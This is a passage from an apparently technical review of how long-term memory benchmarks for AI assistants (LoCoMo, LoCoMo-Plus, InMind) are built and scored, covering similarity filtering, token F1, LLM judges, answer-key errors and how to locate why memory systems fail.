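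Shi's results partly fit this argument. After training on links that models had invented, the search found 83.1% of LoCoMo-Plus's cues but only 27.7% of InMind's. However, the training raised recall by 22 points on InMind, compared with 12 on LoCoMo-Plus, so models can evidently invent some links of the kind found in official documents.

Shi's trained search still beat the untrained one on the students' probes, where people chose the links. It ranked the cue first for 80.0% of these probes, compared with 72.5% for the untrained search. On the 99 probes with no shared content words, it also raised the final score by 12.1 points, slightly more than the 10.4 points on the original probes. People and models therefore seem to produce many of the same links, at least when a model has written the cue and the writers know which type of link to aim for.

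The objection is still a good reason not to let one model write every item. If it is right, models are even worse at applying what they remember than their LoCoMo-Plus scores suggest. The choice of model also affects how disconnected the later message is from the earlier one. In a small pilot, Shi gave three models the same instructions and measured the average similarity between the two messages. It was 0.511 for gpt-4.1-mini, which often continued the earlier topic, and about 0.40 for gpt-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

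Starting from documents limits what a benchmark can cover. Agencies publish advice about nuts and medicines, but none publishes a rule that a manager who protects the team from burnout should notice an exhausted family. Li and colleagues acknowledge that InMind leans towards health and safety and leaves out long-term goals, humour and etiquette. LoCoMo-Plus covers goals and values, for which imagination may be the best source of examples. People could add more examples by drawing on their own lives to write both the cue and the probe.

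### Strict filtering and strained probes

A similarity filter keeps pairs with low scores. A pair can score low because its link depends on knowledge the score doesn't reflect, such as that lilies are poisonous to cats, or because there is hardly any link. A stricter filter keeps a larger share of these barely linked pairs, and only people can remove them.

LoCoMo-Plus's annotators looked for this, but anyone who sees a cue and a probe side by side expects a connection and will usually find one. A stricter check would show people the probe with ten remarks from the same history and ask which of them should affect the reply. If most people pick the cue, the link is real. If their choices are scattered, the probe is too vague, and if they agree on a different remark, the history contains another plausible cue.

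Hu and colleagues also tested people on CUE-Mem, the benchmark of details in the background of photos and voice messages, by having them read the full histories as text. They scored 83.2 on items with explicit evidence and 82.8 on items with implicit evidence. The systems did much worse on the implicit items, and since people did not, ambiguity cannot be the main reason. In CUE-Mem the evidence is hidden but the need for it is clear, so this result does not carry over to LoCoMo-Plus, for which Li and colleagues report no human score. Without one, it is hard to know how much of a low score comes from poor memory and how much from probes that would also confuse people.

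Filtering also biases comparisons between kinds of memory system, because it removes the items on which a similarity search would have worked. Systems that rely on such a search are bound to do badly on the remaining items, while models that read the full history or an always-visible profile are not put at this disadvantage. The filtered score measures how a search performs when similarity fails, but not how often similarity fails for real users. The students' probes suggest that it may fail often, but by no means always.

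It would be better to keep the similar pairs and label them. A designer could record where BM25 and a current embedding model rank each cue, then report separate scores for the cues that a search finds easily and those it doesn't. A system that passes the lemonade question but fails the cinema question relies on matching topics. When better embedding models appear, the designer can update the labels without writing new items.

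### Instructions that give the test away

Disguising a probe doesn't help if the surrounding text reveals that it is a memory test. Li and colleagues object that LoCoMo-style evaluations reveal the type of each question to the model. They compared this with presenting every question as an ordinary turn in the conversation, and found that revealing the type changed the pattern of scores, mainly by raising those for temporal and adversarial questions. The effect could be much larger for implicit constraints, because a one-sentence reminder helped some models a lot on PrefEval.

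LoCoMo-Plus is supposed to present its probes without telling the model that they depend on memory. According to Shi, though, the released code adds an instruction specific to the cognitive items when it builds the model's input. Anyone who uses the code should read that instruction first and run a sample of items without it to see how far the scores fall.

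## Scoring replies and checking the scorer

If the reply to a probe is a date such as "7 May 2023", a short program can score it by comparing it with a reference answer. Scoring a reply to someone who has redesigned a workflow after a scolding from their boss takes some judgement, so the scorer is usually another language model. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and on LoCoMo those mistakes can be larger than the differences between leading systems.

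### What token F1 rewards

Token F1, the word-overlap score from the original LoCoMo, falls when a reply adds words to the reference answer (lower precision, *P*) or leaves some out (lower recall, *R*). The table shows token F1 for replies to the question "When did Caroline go to the support group?", whose reference answer is "7 May 2023".

| Reply | Is it right? | *P* | *R* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
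| 7 May 2023 | Yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| 8 May 2023 | No | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Sometime in May 2023 | Too vague | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| One day before 8 May 2023 | Yes | 2/6 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| Caroline said she went to her support group on 7 May 2023 | Yes | 3/12 | 3/3 | 0.40 |

The wrong date scores higher than two of the three correct replies. F1 gives "7" no more weight than "2023", although a system is most likely to get the day wrong.

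F1 penalizes longer replies. If a reply of *n* words contains all *r* words of the reference, then F1 = 2*r* / (*n* + *r*). A three-word date scores 1.00 on its own, 0.40 in a 12-word sentence and 0.18 in a 30-word paragraph.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores of real models. For several commercial models, they compared average reply length with F1 and three similar measures: exact match, BLEU and ROUGE. Scores peaked near 5.18 tokens, the average length of LoCoMo's reference answers, and were lower for models that wrote less or more. The models differ in more than length, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the formula predicts the same curve.

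Response format alone can make a model's memory appear to improve. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of supplying evidence to a Grok model on LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions. The more elaborate one scored 2.02 points higher when F1 covered the whole response, but 0.04 points lower when F1 covered only the final answer line. In a second run, the same change in scoring turned a 0.66-point gain into a 0.70-point loss.

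Many researchers deal with this by asking the model for short answers. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) reproduces two common instructions, one to use exact words from the context whenever possible and the other to answer in fewer than five or six words. Short answers make F1 fairer on dates and names, but the system is then tested in a style few people would want from an assistant.

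Other string rules have the opposite bias. The Mem0 script that Tanguturi criticises searches the reply for the reference answer's wording, so it passes a long reply that happens to include the phrase and fails a brief paraphrase. Tanguturi's own system got 8.8% of 476 questions right under this rule, which could reflect poor memory, wording that differed from the reference, or both.

Which set-up scores best can also depend on whether the metric is F1 or an LLM judge. In *Cognis*, Daftari, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four embedding models in their company's memory system. On the questions they label single-hop, Gemma Embed had the lowest F1 (40.94) but the highest judge score (71.88). Nomic Embed had the highest F1 (50.23) but a lower judge score (69.15).

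### Telling the model what kind of question it faces

Li and colleagues call revealing a question's type "task disclosure." It raised scores on temporal and adversarial questions with both models and both scoring methods they tried.

Such help can raise scores most on those two types. A model warned about unanswerable questions needs only to refuse, and one told to produce a date will look for dates and write its answer in the expected format. A rise in the adversarial score after such a warning is weak evidence that the model remembers who ran the charity race. Comparisons between types are also unreliable, because each type comes with a different amount of help.

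Using one instruction for all questions removes the differences in prompting between question types, but the instruction can still reveal a lot about how to answer. The LoCoMo prompt in the *RL-Guided Temporal Localization* paper tells the model to retrieve information from conversation memories, pay special attention to timestamps, and convert expressions such as "last year" into dates. This is reasonable for an application that answers questions about a chat log, but a user asking about a new TV series wouldn't normally tell the model to consult its memories.

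In LoCoMo-Plus, Li and colleagues therefore tell the judge, rather than the model, the type of each item. The model should see only the conversation, and the judge applies a rule written for that type. Withholding the type from the model makes a judge more necessary, because a model that takes the question for ordinary conversation will answer in sentences, which would lower its F1 score.

### Multiple choice

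Multiple choice avoids both F1 and the judge. The system picks an option, and a program checks the letter. The score does need a correction for guessing. If a system either knows the answer or guesses at random among *k* options, and scores *s*, then the share it knows is

(*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

The best early-2025 score on PersonaMem, 52% with four options, would be 36% after correcting for random guessing. This is only a rough guide because models don't guess at random. They may pick longer options, or ones that mention the past, more often.

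The bigger problem for implicit constraints is that the options contain hints. Suppose the TV question comes with four possible replies, one of which suggests waiting until after the exam. The model no longer has to work out that an exam matters, only to check whether there was one. If the memory system searches with both the question and the options, the word "exam" will also lead it to the cue, removing the semantic disconnect the designer created.

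A designer can reduce both problems by running the search on the probe alone and by giving every option a plausible reason from someone's life. The replies might mention an exam, a tight budget, a new baby and a promise to watch the series with a friend. Choosing correctly then depends on knowing which reason applies to this user. The test still cannot measure whether the system would have taken the exam into account unprompted, which is what a user would notice.

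### The judge in LoCoMo-Plus

Li and colleagues give their judge one of four sets of instructions, depending on the item.

| Kind of item | Grades | A reply is correct if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop, multi-hop and open-domain questions | Correct, partial, wrong | matches the reference or reaches it by sound inference |
| Temporal questions | Correct, wrong | gives exactly the right date, duration or order |
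| Adversarial questions | Correct, wrong | declines to answer or points out that the event never happened |
| Implicit constraints | Correct, wrong | "explicitly acknowledges or adapts to" the cue |

The middle grade is for answers that are right but too general. If someone ate grilled salmon and the system says "seafood", the answer shows some recall, and Li and colleagues don't want to treat it like an invented one. They give no partial credit for dates that are close but wrong. Daftari and colleagues' judge, however, accepts answers to temporal questions that are off by one, so it might pass "8 May 2023", which the LoCoMo-Plus judge should fail.

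Partial credit also produces the most disagreement between judges and people. For *A-TMA* (2026), a person re-marked 50 LoCoMo answers that Llama 3.3 70B had graded as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The two gave the same grade 72% of the time. They agreed on 80% of the full sample of 100 answers, which included another dataset, and on 93% when "correct" and "partially correct" counted as one grade. The remaining disagreements mostly involved relative dates and answers that named the right thing but left out a necessary detail.

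Replies to questions with implicit constraints get one of only two grades. A reply is wrong if it "completely ignores" the cue and is generic. Many replies neither completely ignore the cue nor explicitly acknowledge it, and the judge's instructions give little guidance on how to grade them.

### Agreement with people and with a second judge

Li and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by comparing its grades with those of two human annotators. The judge's agreement was 0.80 with one annotator and 0.82 with the other, somewhat lower than the 0.90 between the two annotators.

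How good 0.80 is depends on how many replies pass. Most models score between 10% and 26% on LoCoMo-Plus's implicit constraints. If 20% of the replies in a sample deserve to pass, a judge that fails everything will agree with a perfect marker 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

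Suppose the published figures are simple shares of matching grades and each marker passes 20% of replies. Then *p*ₑ is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa is about 0.4 between judge and person and 0.7 between the two people. If each marker passes half the replies, the kappas are about 0.6 and 0.8. Reporting kappa, or separate error rates for good and bad replies, would show which case is closer to the truth.

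When scores are low, wrongly passing bad replies distorts them more than wrongly failing good ones. A judge that passes one bad reply in ten would give a score of about 10% to a system that remembers nothing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.57% on the implicit constraints, so we can't tell from that figure whether it applied any of the cues. A judge that fails one good reply in ten would only lower a correct score of 20% to 18%.

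Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the replies of six Qwen models as a second judge, alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges' scores differed by 0.68 to 3.33 points, and the order of the six models stayed the same. These are average scores on the original LoCoMo questions, and they range from 42% to 63%. The same models scored between 10% and 19% on implicit constraints, where a shift of three points would be about a third of Qwen2.5-7B's score. The test therefore supports the judge on facts but doesn't show how much a different judge would change the implicit-constraint scores, which are new in LoCoMo-Plus.

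Other tests of factual answers also find that changing the judge affects rankings less than scores. *EvalMem* (2026) used GPT-4o to re-mark seven systems' LoCoMo answers, which GPT-5-mini had already judged. Scores moved by at most 0.6 points and no system changed rank. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) used four judges on 100 LoCoMo probes. All four ranked the same method first, but correlations between their scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the strictest and DeepSeek-v3.2 the most lenient. Scores from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

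The judge may change unintentionally. According to Penfield Labs, the LoCoMo-Plus code uses gpt-4o-mini by default, which is neither of the models in the published tests. Using the same judge doesn't guarantee the same result either. Shi reran the memory system T-Mem on LoCoMo-Plus with T-Mem's own judge prompt and got 51.9, compared with the published 74.81.

Some teams run the judge three times on every answer. *Mem++* (2026) averages the three scores, and the *RL-Guided Temporal Localization* paper takes a majority vote. This reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct for overly lenient grading instructions, since all three runs use them.

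### Does a good reply have to mention the scolding?

Even a judge that applied the LoCoMo-Plus rule perfectly might not pick out the best replies. In the workflow item, the speaker feels hollow and can't stop thinking about a mistake their boss yelled at them over. Weeks later, they say they have redesigned the process so the mistake can't happen again and have asked two coworkers to double-check it. Li and colleagues expect a system to connect these precautions with the earlier distress.

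The judge's instructions cover only whether a reply shows awareness of the cue, and don't mention kindness or usefulness. "Smart move. Did your coworkers spot anything?" should fail under the rule because a system with no memory could have produced it, even though it would be a good reply from a friend who remembered everything. "After the way your boss yelled at you, I can see why you want it checked twice" passes. "Is this because your boss yelled at you and you felt hollow?" also passes, although many people would find it unpleasant.

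A harder case is "It sounds as if you've really dealt with that mistake. I hope you can stop going over it now." This reply draws on the earlier remark about not being able to stop thinking about the mistake, and it offers some reassurance without mentioning the boss again. It adapts to the cue, so it should pass. But the instructions describe a correct reply as one that "proves recall", and this one is weak evidence of recall because the probe itself mentions the mistake. Chang and Chen use the term "silent grounding" for cases like this, where memory improves a reply without appearing in it.

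A good reply therefore doesn't have to mention the scolding. The speaker is reporting something they have done well and may not want to be reminded of how they felt. The anxiety is also a guess, since people redesign workflows after a mistake because it is good practice. A reply that tells the speaker they are still anxious could be wrong as well as tactless.

The rule is sensible, though, in that it is meant to exclude replies in *A_c* that need no memory, such as "Smart move". But it also makes the benchmark favour replies that mention what the user said before over replies that tactfully leave it unsaid. A developer could raise the score by telling the model to begin every reply with something the user said before. Every implicit item in LoCoMo-Plus has a relevant cue, so this habit would not lower the score on those items, even if users found it tiresome.

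The conflict is much weaker for probes that ask for advice. A system that remembers the exam can show it by recommending that the user put off the series, which is also the advice the user needs. The boss item doesn't call for a recommendation, so a system can show that it remembers only by mentioning what it remembers.

One remedy is to give each reply two marks, one for whether someone who knew about the cue would consider the reply appropriate, and one for whether the reply reveals knowledge of the cue. "Smart move" would get only the first mark, and the question about feeling hollow would get only the second. *Mem++* describes a similar approach for OrgMemBench, a workplace benchmark in which the judge checks each answer against several separate points (247 across 73 questions).

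The human agreement of 0.90 suggests that people can follow the rule fairly consistently, but it doesn't resolve any of this, because both annotators applied the shared protocol. To test whether the rule picks the right replies, researchers could show people the conversation and several replies, without the rule, and ask which reply they would most like to receive.

### Ninety-nine errors in LoCoMo's answer key

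Scoring replies against a reference answer avoids disagreements about tact, but it works only if the reference is right. Penfield Labs checked the 1,540 answerable questions in LoCoMo and found 99 errors that affect scores, or 6.4%. If the judge followed the answer key strictly, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%.

Some of the errors are in questions that require information no system receives. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty" and the caption describes a red sports car. The car's name appears in the search text that someone used to find the photo, but memory systems don't read that text. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that correctly tracks who said what will lose marks.

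Penfield Labs has a conflict of interest in auditing LoCoMo because it works on its own memory project and has something to gain if its rivals' scores look unreliable. But it has published all 99 errors it found, along with its method and scripts, so anyone can check the errors against the conversations.

In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 19 wrong reference answers among the 314 answerable questions on LoCoMo's last two conversations. That is 6.1%, close to Penfield Labs' rate, which would predict about 20 errors. The two teams may not have flagged the same questions.

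Li and colleagues encountered one of these errors while checking their judge. In the conversation, Melanie says that she ran a charity race "last Saturday", but the reference answer gives the Sunday before 25 May 2023. A model answered Saturday. Both human annotators marked it wrong because they relied on the reference, whereas the LLM judge marked it correct, with the explanation that the reference contradicted the conversation. Li and colleagues present this as a sign that the judge is reliable. The result is encouraging, but their published instructions for temporal questions give the judge only the question, the reference and the reply, and a judge cannot detect a wrong reference from these alone.

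LoCoMo-Plus reuses the 1,540 questions, including the errors in their answer key, as Penfield Labs points out. These errors don't affect the implicit constraints, which have no answer key. Correcting the key would mostly raise the factual scores of systems that now lose marks unfairly, so the gap Li and colleagues report between the two kinds of memory would probably grow slightly.

### A judge that accepts the right topic

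Penfield Labs also tested gpt-4o-mini, the judge used in many published LoCoMo evaluations, by writing a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions. The judge accepted 62.81% of the answers that were on topic but gave no correct detail, but it rejected about 89% of those with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date.

The judge's instructions explain much of this. The version that Bao and colleagues reproduce tells the judge to be "generous" and to count an answer as correct "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". In the prompt's example, the correct answer is a shell necklace, but a judge that took the instruction literally would have to accept "some kind of jewellery". The instruction was presumably meant to allow for paraphrases and longer replies, which F1 unfairly penalises.

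This leniency inflates some systems' scores more than others. Suppose two systems each answer 70% of the questions correctly. The first system's wrong answers are vague but on the right topic, while the second's give a wrong name or date. With Penfield Labs' acceptance rates, the first would score about 70 + 0.63 × 30 = 89% and the second about 70 + 0.11 × 30 = 73%. The 16-point gap would come entirely from the type of wrong answer. A search that finds the right session but not the right sentence tends to produce vague, on-topic answers.

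Penfield Labs argues that score differences below 63 points can't be interpreted. That does not follow, because the judge's acceptance rate applies only to vague wrong answers. If two systems seldom give such answers, or give them equally often, accepting them hardly affects the comparison.

Yu and colleagues had three experts check all 3,768 of their judge's verdicts on LoCoMo, covering 12 methods. The experts overturned 294 verdicts. In 293 of these, the judge had rejected a correct answer, and in the other it had accepted a wrong one. Correcting the verdicts raised every method's score by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

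Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger judge than the one in the other audit, with what they describe as LoCoMo's official judging instructions. They examined answers from working systems, while the other audit used answers written to fool the judge. Their experts could also see each verdict while checking it, which may have made them less likely to question an acceptance, but they readily overturned rejections. The judge had marked "3" wrong when the reference answer was "3 weddings", had not matched "last week" to the right date, and had overlooked correct answers followed by a cautious remark such as "no exact date is given".

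A strict judge can also distort rankings. Before correction, NanoMemory, which uses extra processing to condense retrieved conversation for each question, scored 68%, and a plain search returning 20 messages scored 67%. After correction, the plain search led by 74% to 72%, so the extra processing no longer appeared to improve the score.

Results from other benchmarks fall between those of the two audits. *MemLens* (2026), a memory benchmark with images, compared an LLM judge with fixed rules on questions that have a definite answer. The judge accepted answers that the rules marked wrong on 5.4% of items and rejected answers that the rules marked right on 1.0%. Three systems dropped out of the top ten under the fixed rules, and all three wrote long justifications. On *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, manual checks found that the judge, DeepSeek-R1, made errors on 6.2% of questions, including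 21 wrong answers that it marked as correct.

The direction of the error depends on the model, the instructions and the answers, so a validation for one benchmark may not hold for another. A useful check would include both real answers from each system and deliberately vague ones, and the people marking them should not see the judge's verdict. *EvalMem* hid both the verdict and the system's name from its annotators. The few disagreements it found suggest which replies to include: long answers that mix the current value with outdated ones, refusals followed by a guess, and dates written in a different form.

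### What a score above 93.6% means

If Penfield Labs' count is right, at most 1,441 of the 1,540 reference answers (93.6%) are reliable. Zep's reported score of 94.7% and the 96.1% reported by ZeroMemory and ByteRover are both higher than that. A score of 96.1% means about 1,480 correct verdicts, so even if the system got every other question right, the scorer must have marked its answers to at least 39 of the 99 faulty questions as correct.

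This can happen without cheating. A lenient judge may accept "a red sports car" for the Ferrari, and so give a correct answer its mark despite the error in the key. The system may also make the same mistake as the key, for example by confusing the two speakers. Or its developers may have adjusted it to the ten public conversations until its answers matched the references, errors included. Readers can't tell from the total score which of these happened, and only the first is compatible with good memory. Penfield's remark that 100% is "mathematically excluded" is too strong, because it holds only for correct answers under a strict judge.

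Scores just below the limit are also hard to interpret. SoMem's best result, 93.25%, is five questions short of the limit of 1,441. It could come from a nearly perfect system, or from a weaker one whose judge accepted some vague answers.

The limit changes with the set of questions. In *Synthius-Mem*, Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026) report 94.37% for their company's system on 1,813 questions, including adversarial ones. The limit for that set is 94.5% if it contains all 99 errors and no others. They also describe their result as better than human performance, which they give as 87.9. That figure is the F1 score from 2024, and F1 deducts marks for answering in a full sentence, which an LLM judge would not have done.

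## Finding out why a system failed

xMemory failed one InMind item by giving a user with a tree-nut allergy a recipe for almond-flour macarons. The failing mark alone doesn't show why. The system may never have stored the allergy, or it may have stored it but not given it to the model. The model may also have read about the allergy and written the recipe anyway. A developer would need to improve the record-writing in the first case, the search in the second, and the model or its instructions in the third.

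### Replacing one part at a time

One way to locate the fault is to replace part of the system with a perfect substitute and see how much the score rises. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes three runs of this kind. In the baseline run, the system works normally and has accuracy *A*₁. In another run, the system writes its own records but a perfect search picks the right ones, giving *A*₂. In the last, the model receives the original evidence, giving *A*₃. The failure rate then splits into three parts:

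1 − *A*₁ = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) + (*A*₃ − *A*₂) + (1 − *A*₃)

Here *A*₂ − *A*₁ is the loss from searching, *A*₃ − *A*₂ is the loss from writing, and 1 − *A*₃ is the loss from not using evidence that the model has read.

The main cause of failure can depend on the kind of memory a system uses. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, ran a similar test on 48 artificial histories with two small open models. When a model condensed the history into notes, 80% of the lost accuracy came from writing the notes, so a better search would do little to help. When the system kept the raw text and searched it, 81% of the loss came from the search.

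A tester can also inspect the store directly. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had assistants help 50 simulated users with everyday tasks, then tried to reconstruct 31 hidden facts about each user from what the assistants had stored. Reconstructions from the whole store scored between 0.61 and 0.62 out of 1 for A-Mem, Mem0 and a store of raw turns. The scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.54 when the reconstructions used only the five records that each system's search returned. The drop reflects information that the system had stored but its search didn't return.

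For the macaron item, a few cheap checks give most of the same information:

| What the tester observes | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The system can't answer "What am I allergic to?", and the allergy isn't in the store | Writing or storing |
| The system answers that question, but the text it gives the model for the macaron request omits the allergy | Selecting |
| The text includes the allergy and the reply ignores it, but the model does warn the user when the allergy is right beside the request | The model overlooks the allergy among other text |
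| The model gives no warning even then | The model doesn't know about the almond flour, or doesn't act on it |

### From public documents to 125 items

InMind, which Li and colleagues released in July 2026, includes most of these checks in every item. The researchers ask a direct and an indirect question about each fact. They also ask the indirect question with the fact right beside it, to test whether the model knows the connection. To measure target recall in ordinary runs, a judge reads the text that the memory system gave the model, without seeing the reply, and decides whether it contains the fact.

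Li and colleagues took their mix of subjects from Anthropic's analysis of 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, then sampled 3,380 passages from public documents such as drug labels, workplace safety rules and product recalls. A language model read one passage at a time and either rejected it or wrote an item using only connections that the passage stated. For example, one item uses the rule that someone with a pending US green card application can jeopardise it by leaving the country without a travel permit. The user mentions the application and later asks whether there is anything to know before a short trip to Canada.

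Of the 1,000 candidates, 300 passed the similarity filter. Another model then removed facts that contradicted the shared history, such as a cat in a household without pets. Experts checked that the source supported the connection, that the fact changed the answer, and that the probe gave no obvious hint. They rewrote some items and rejected others. After both checks, 113 items remained, and experts wrote 12 more for subjects with few public sources.

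Every item uses the same 47-session history. In the standard procedure, the system processes eight sessions, then a ninth with the fact and a short acknowledgement added at the end, then the other 38. It receives the direct question and the indirect probe only after the last session.

### Almond flour and mango filling

The table gives the results in per cent. The memory systems and plain retrieval all use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the larger of the two embedding models that Li and colleagues tried.

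| | Direct question | Target recall | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact right beside the probe | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| xMemory | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Always-visible profile | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |

GPT-5-mini wrote the replies in every row, so a lack of knowledge about almond flour or green cards cannot explain the drop from 84.0% to 16.0% or less. With 125 items, the 95% confidence intervals for those two scores are 76.6–89.4% and 10.6–23.4%, so chance cannot explain the drop either.

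When given the allergy alongside the request, GPT-5-mini warned that classic macarons are unsafe for this user and gave a recipe for nut-free meringue biscuits. xMemory's recipe began with 110 grams of almond flour and suggested a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession". The system had therefore retrieved the user's taste in food but missed their potentially dangerous allergy.

Li and colleagues conclude that storage was not the problem, because most systems answered the direct questions almost perfectly. That is convincing for the systems as tested, but some of them had little chance to lose the fact. The researchers appended the raw remark to A-Mem's finished, read-only store, where no later session could overwrite it, and indexed the raw remark in a copy of HippoRAG 2's finished store. Mem0, which had to extract the fact from the conversation and keep it through the remaining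 sessions, answered only 76.8% of the direct questions. For roughly a quarter of the items, its failure on the indirect probe could have started with a missing or damaged record.

### The case against searching by similarity

Li and colleagues argue that these systems fail because of how they search, and that improving the same kind of search won't fix the problem. The search relies on what they call the retrieval hypothesis, which is that if the system needs a memory *m* to answer a message *q*, it can find *m* using some relevance score computed from *q*. This holds for "What am I allergic to?" but fails for the macaron request, because neither the request nor the allergy remark mentions the almond flour that links them.

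If they are right, a system should do well on direct questions and when it is shown the fact, but badly on indirect probes. If the system had forgotten the fact, it would also do badly on direct questions, and if the model were too weak, it would fail even when shown the fact. The results for most systems closely match the prediction.

The researchers also tested two possible remedies. Replacing MiniLM, a small embedding model, with text-embedding-3-large raised target recall for all six memory systems, but never above 12.0%. The other remedy, A-RAG, lets a model plan its own searches and make up to 15 rounds of them, but this doesn't help much if every search is related to macarons. A-RAG applied the fact only 4.8% of the time with MiniLM and 7.2% with the larger model.

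The MiniLM results need care because Li and colleagues also used MiniLM to filter the items. Plain retrieval with MiniLM returned five of 487 pieces of conversation and found the fact for 0.8% of the probes. Picking five at random would have found it about 1.0% of the time. This result was almost guaranteed because the filter had removed the pairs that MiniLM could easily match. Text-embedding-3-large is a fairer test because Li and colleagues didn't use it for filtering.

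The argument also applies only to quick similarity searches, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A system could satisfy the retrieval hypothesis by having a language model compare every stored fact with every new message, but this would take much more computation. *Jetriever* (2026) takes a related approach, selecting memories by their usefulness to the reply. It points out that a system can inspect every memory it has stored, even though nobody can list every hazard in advance. Shi's trained search suggests that an ordinary search can learn some of these links too.

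### Why one profile works and MemoryOS's doesn't

GPT-5-mini rewrites the profile, a 200-line text file, after each session. The profile is always visible, so it needs no search. Its score of 68.8% supports the claim that selecting information is the main problem.

The remaining gap to 84.0% probably comes from the model overlooking facts in the file. The system answered 98.4% of the direct questions, so the file nearly always contained the fact. If the file contained it 98.4% of the time, the model applied it in about 70% of those cases (68.8 / 98.4), compared with 84% when the fact appeared alone beside the probe. Showing the fact alone also hints that it is relevant.

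MemoryOS also keeps a profile of the user, but it scored only 14.4%. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, explain how information gets into that profile. The system groups exchanges by topic and gives each topic a "heat" score:

heat = *N* + *L* + *R*

*N* is the number of times the system has retrieved the topic, *L* is the number of exchanges about it, and *R* falls from 1 towards 0 with time since the last retrieval. A topic's heat must exceed 5 before the system copies information from it into long-term memory. A single remark about an allergy has *N* = 0, *L* = 1 and *R* of at most 1, so its heat cannot exceed 2. Five exchanges about mangoes would be enough to exceed 5.

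The allergy could still reach the model if the system files it under a larger topic, such as cooking. But MemoryOS stores individual facts in a list of 100 entries that drops the oldest when it is full, and in Kang and colleagues' design the model receives only the ten entries most similar to the new message. A fact in long-term memory may therefore have to pass another similarity search. MemoryOS's target recall of 7.2% shows that the decisive fact seldom reached the model.

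Under the text file's instructions, GPT-5-mini should instead save a fact only if it would change the assistant's advice, or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user. This is a much better reason to remember an allergy than how often the user has mentioned it. Li and colleagues call the choice of what stays visible "routing" and regard it as the main open problem.

However, the instructions describe InMind's items almost exactly, since they mention "constraints, risks, needs" and most of the items are constraints or risks. The profile might do worse on LoCoMo-Plus, where a passing remark about saving for a convertible could look too trivial to record. The answering model is also told to use the file to personalise its replies, and this kind of reminder raised some scores sharply on PrefEval.

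### Passes that need no memory

Plain retrieval applied the fact for 16.0% of the probes, but the fact reached the model for only 6.4%. Some replies must have passed without it. To estimate how many, let *r* be target recall, *p* the chance of a pass when the fact is in view, and *g* the chance of a pass when it isn't. The overall application rate *A* is then

*A* = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

For plain retrieval with the larger embedding model, *r* = 0.064 and *A* = 0.16. If we take *p* from the run with the fact beside the probe, *p* = 0.84, and

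*g* = (0.16 − 0.064 × 0.84) / (1 − 0.064) ≈ 0.11

The product *r* × *p* is about 0.05, so memory accounts for only about five of the 16 percentage points. The system would have scored about 11% if the model had never received the fact.

This calculation assumes that *p* is the same whether the fact stands alone or among other retrieved text, that the probes for which the search succeeds are no easier than the others, and that the judges are right about both *r* and *A*. For plain retrieval, the value of *p* hardly matters, because *g* stays between 0.10 and 0.17 as *p* ranges from 0 to 1. The raw counts support this, since 20 replies passed and only eight had the fact in view, so at least 12 passed without it.

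The assumption about *p* fails for A-RAG. With *r* = 0.112 and *A* = 0.072, the formula gives a *g* of about −0.02, which is impossible. The fact was in view for 14 probes but only nine replies passed, so *p* was at most 0.64. With so few probes, some of the difference from 0.84 may be due to chance, but A-RAG's long search records may also have made the fact easier to overlook.

An estimated *g* of 0.11 is also surprising because InMind's rule for application requires the fact to be in the text that the model read. If the judge had always followed this rule, *g* would be zero. In one A-RAG run, the retrieved text didn't mention the allergy, but the reply noted that macarons contain almonds and eggs and advised care "if anyone has allergies". The model could have written that for any user. The reply should fail under the rule, but a judge may pass it because the warning is sensible.

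Li and colleagues had an expert check 100 sets of verdicts, and 15 of the application verdicts were wrong. In all 15, GPT-5-mini had passed a reply that should have failed. We can't correct for this by subtracting 15 points from each score, because only about 13% of all the application verdicts were passes, so the sample must have contained more passes than usual. The target-recall judge made three errors in 100, wrongly finding the fact each time, and a 3% error rate matters when most systems' target recall is below 8%.

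The researchers also had GPT-5-mini re-mark the replies only on whether they gave the right warning, without seeing what the system had retrieved. Plain retrieval scored 20.8% and the run with the fact in view scored 85.6%, which puts *g* at about 0.16. A-RAG rose from 7.2% to 29.6%, the highest score of any retrieval method. This is reasonable to measure because a generic warning benefits a user with an allergy, but a system can give one without remembering the allergy, so the score doesn't measure memory.

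The most direct way to find *g* is a no-memory control, which InMind's published results do not include. The tester sends the same probes to the same model with no history and scores the replies the same way. A better control removes only the cue and runs the rest of the history through the memory system, since other retrieved details could also make the model more or less cautious. If a system scores 16% with the cue and 11% without it, the memory has added five percentage points.

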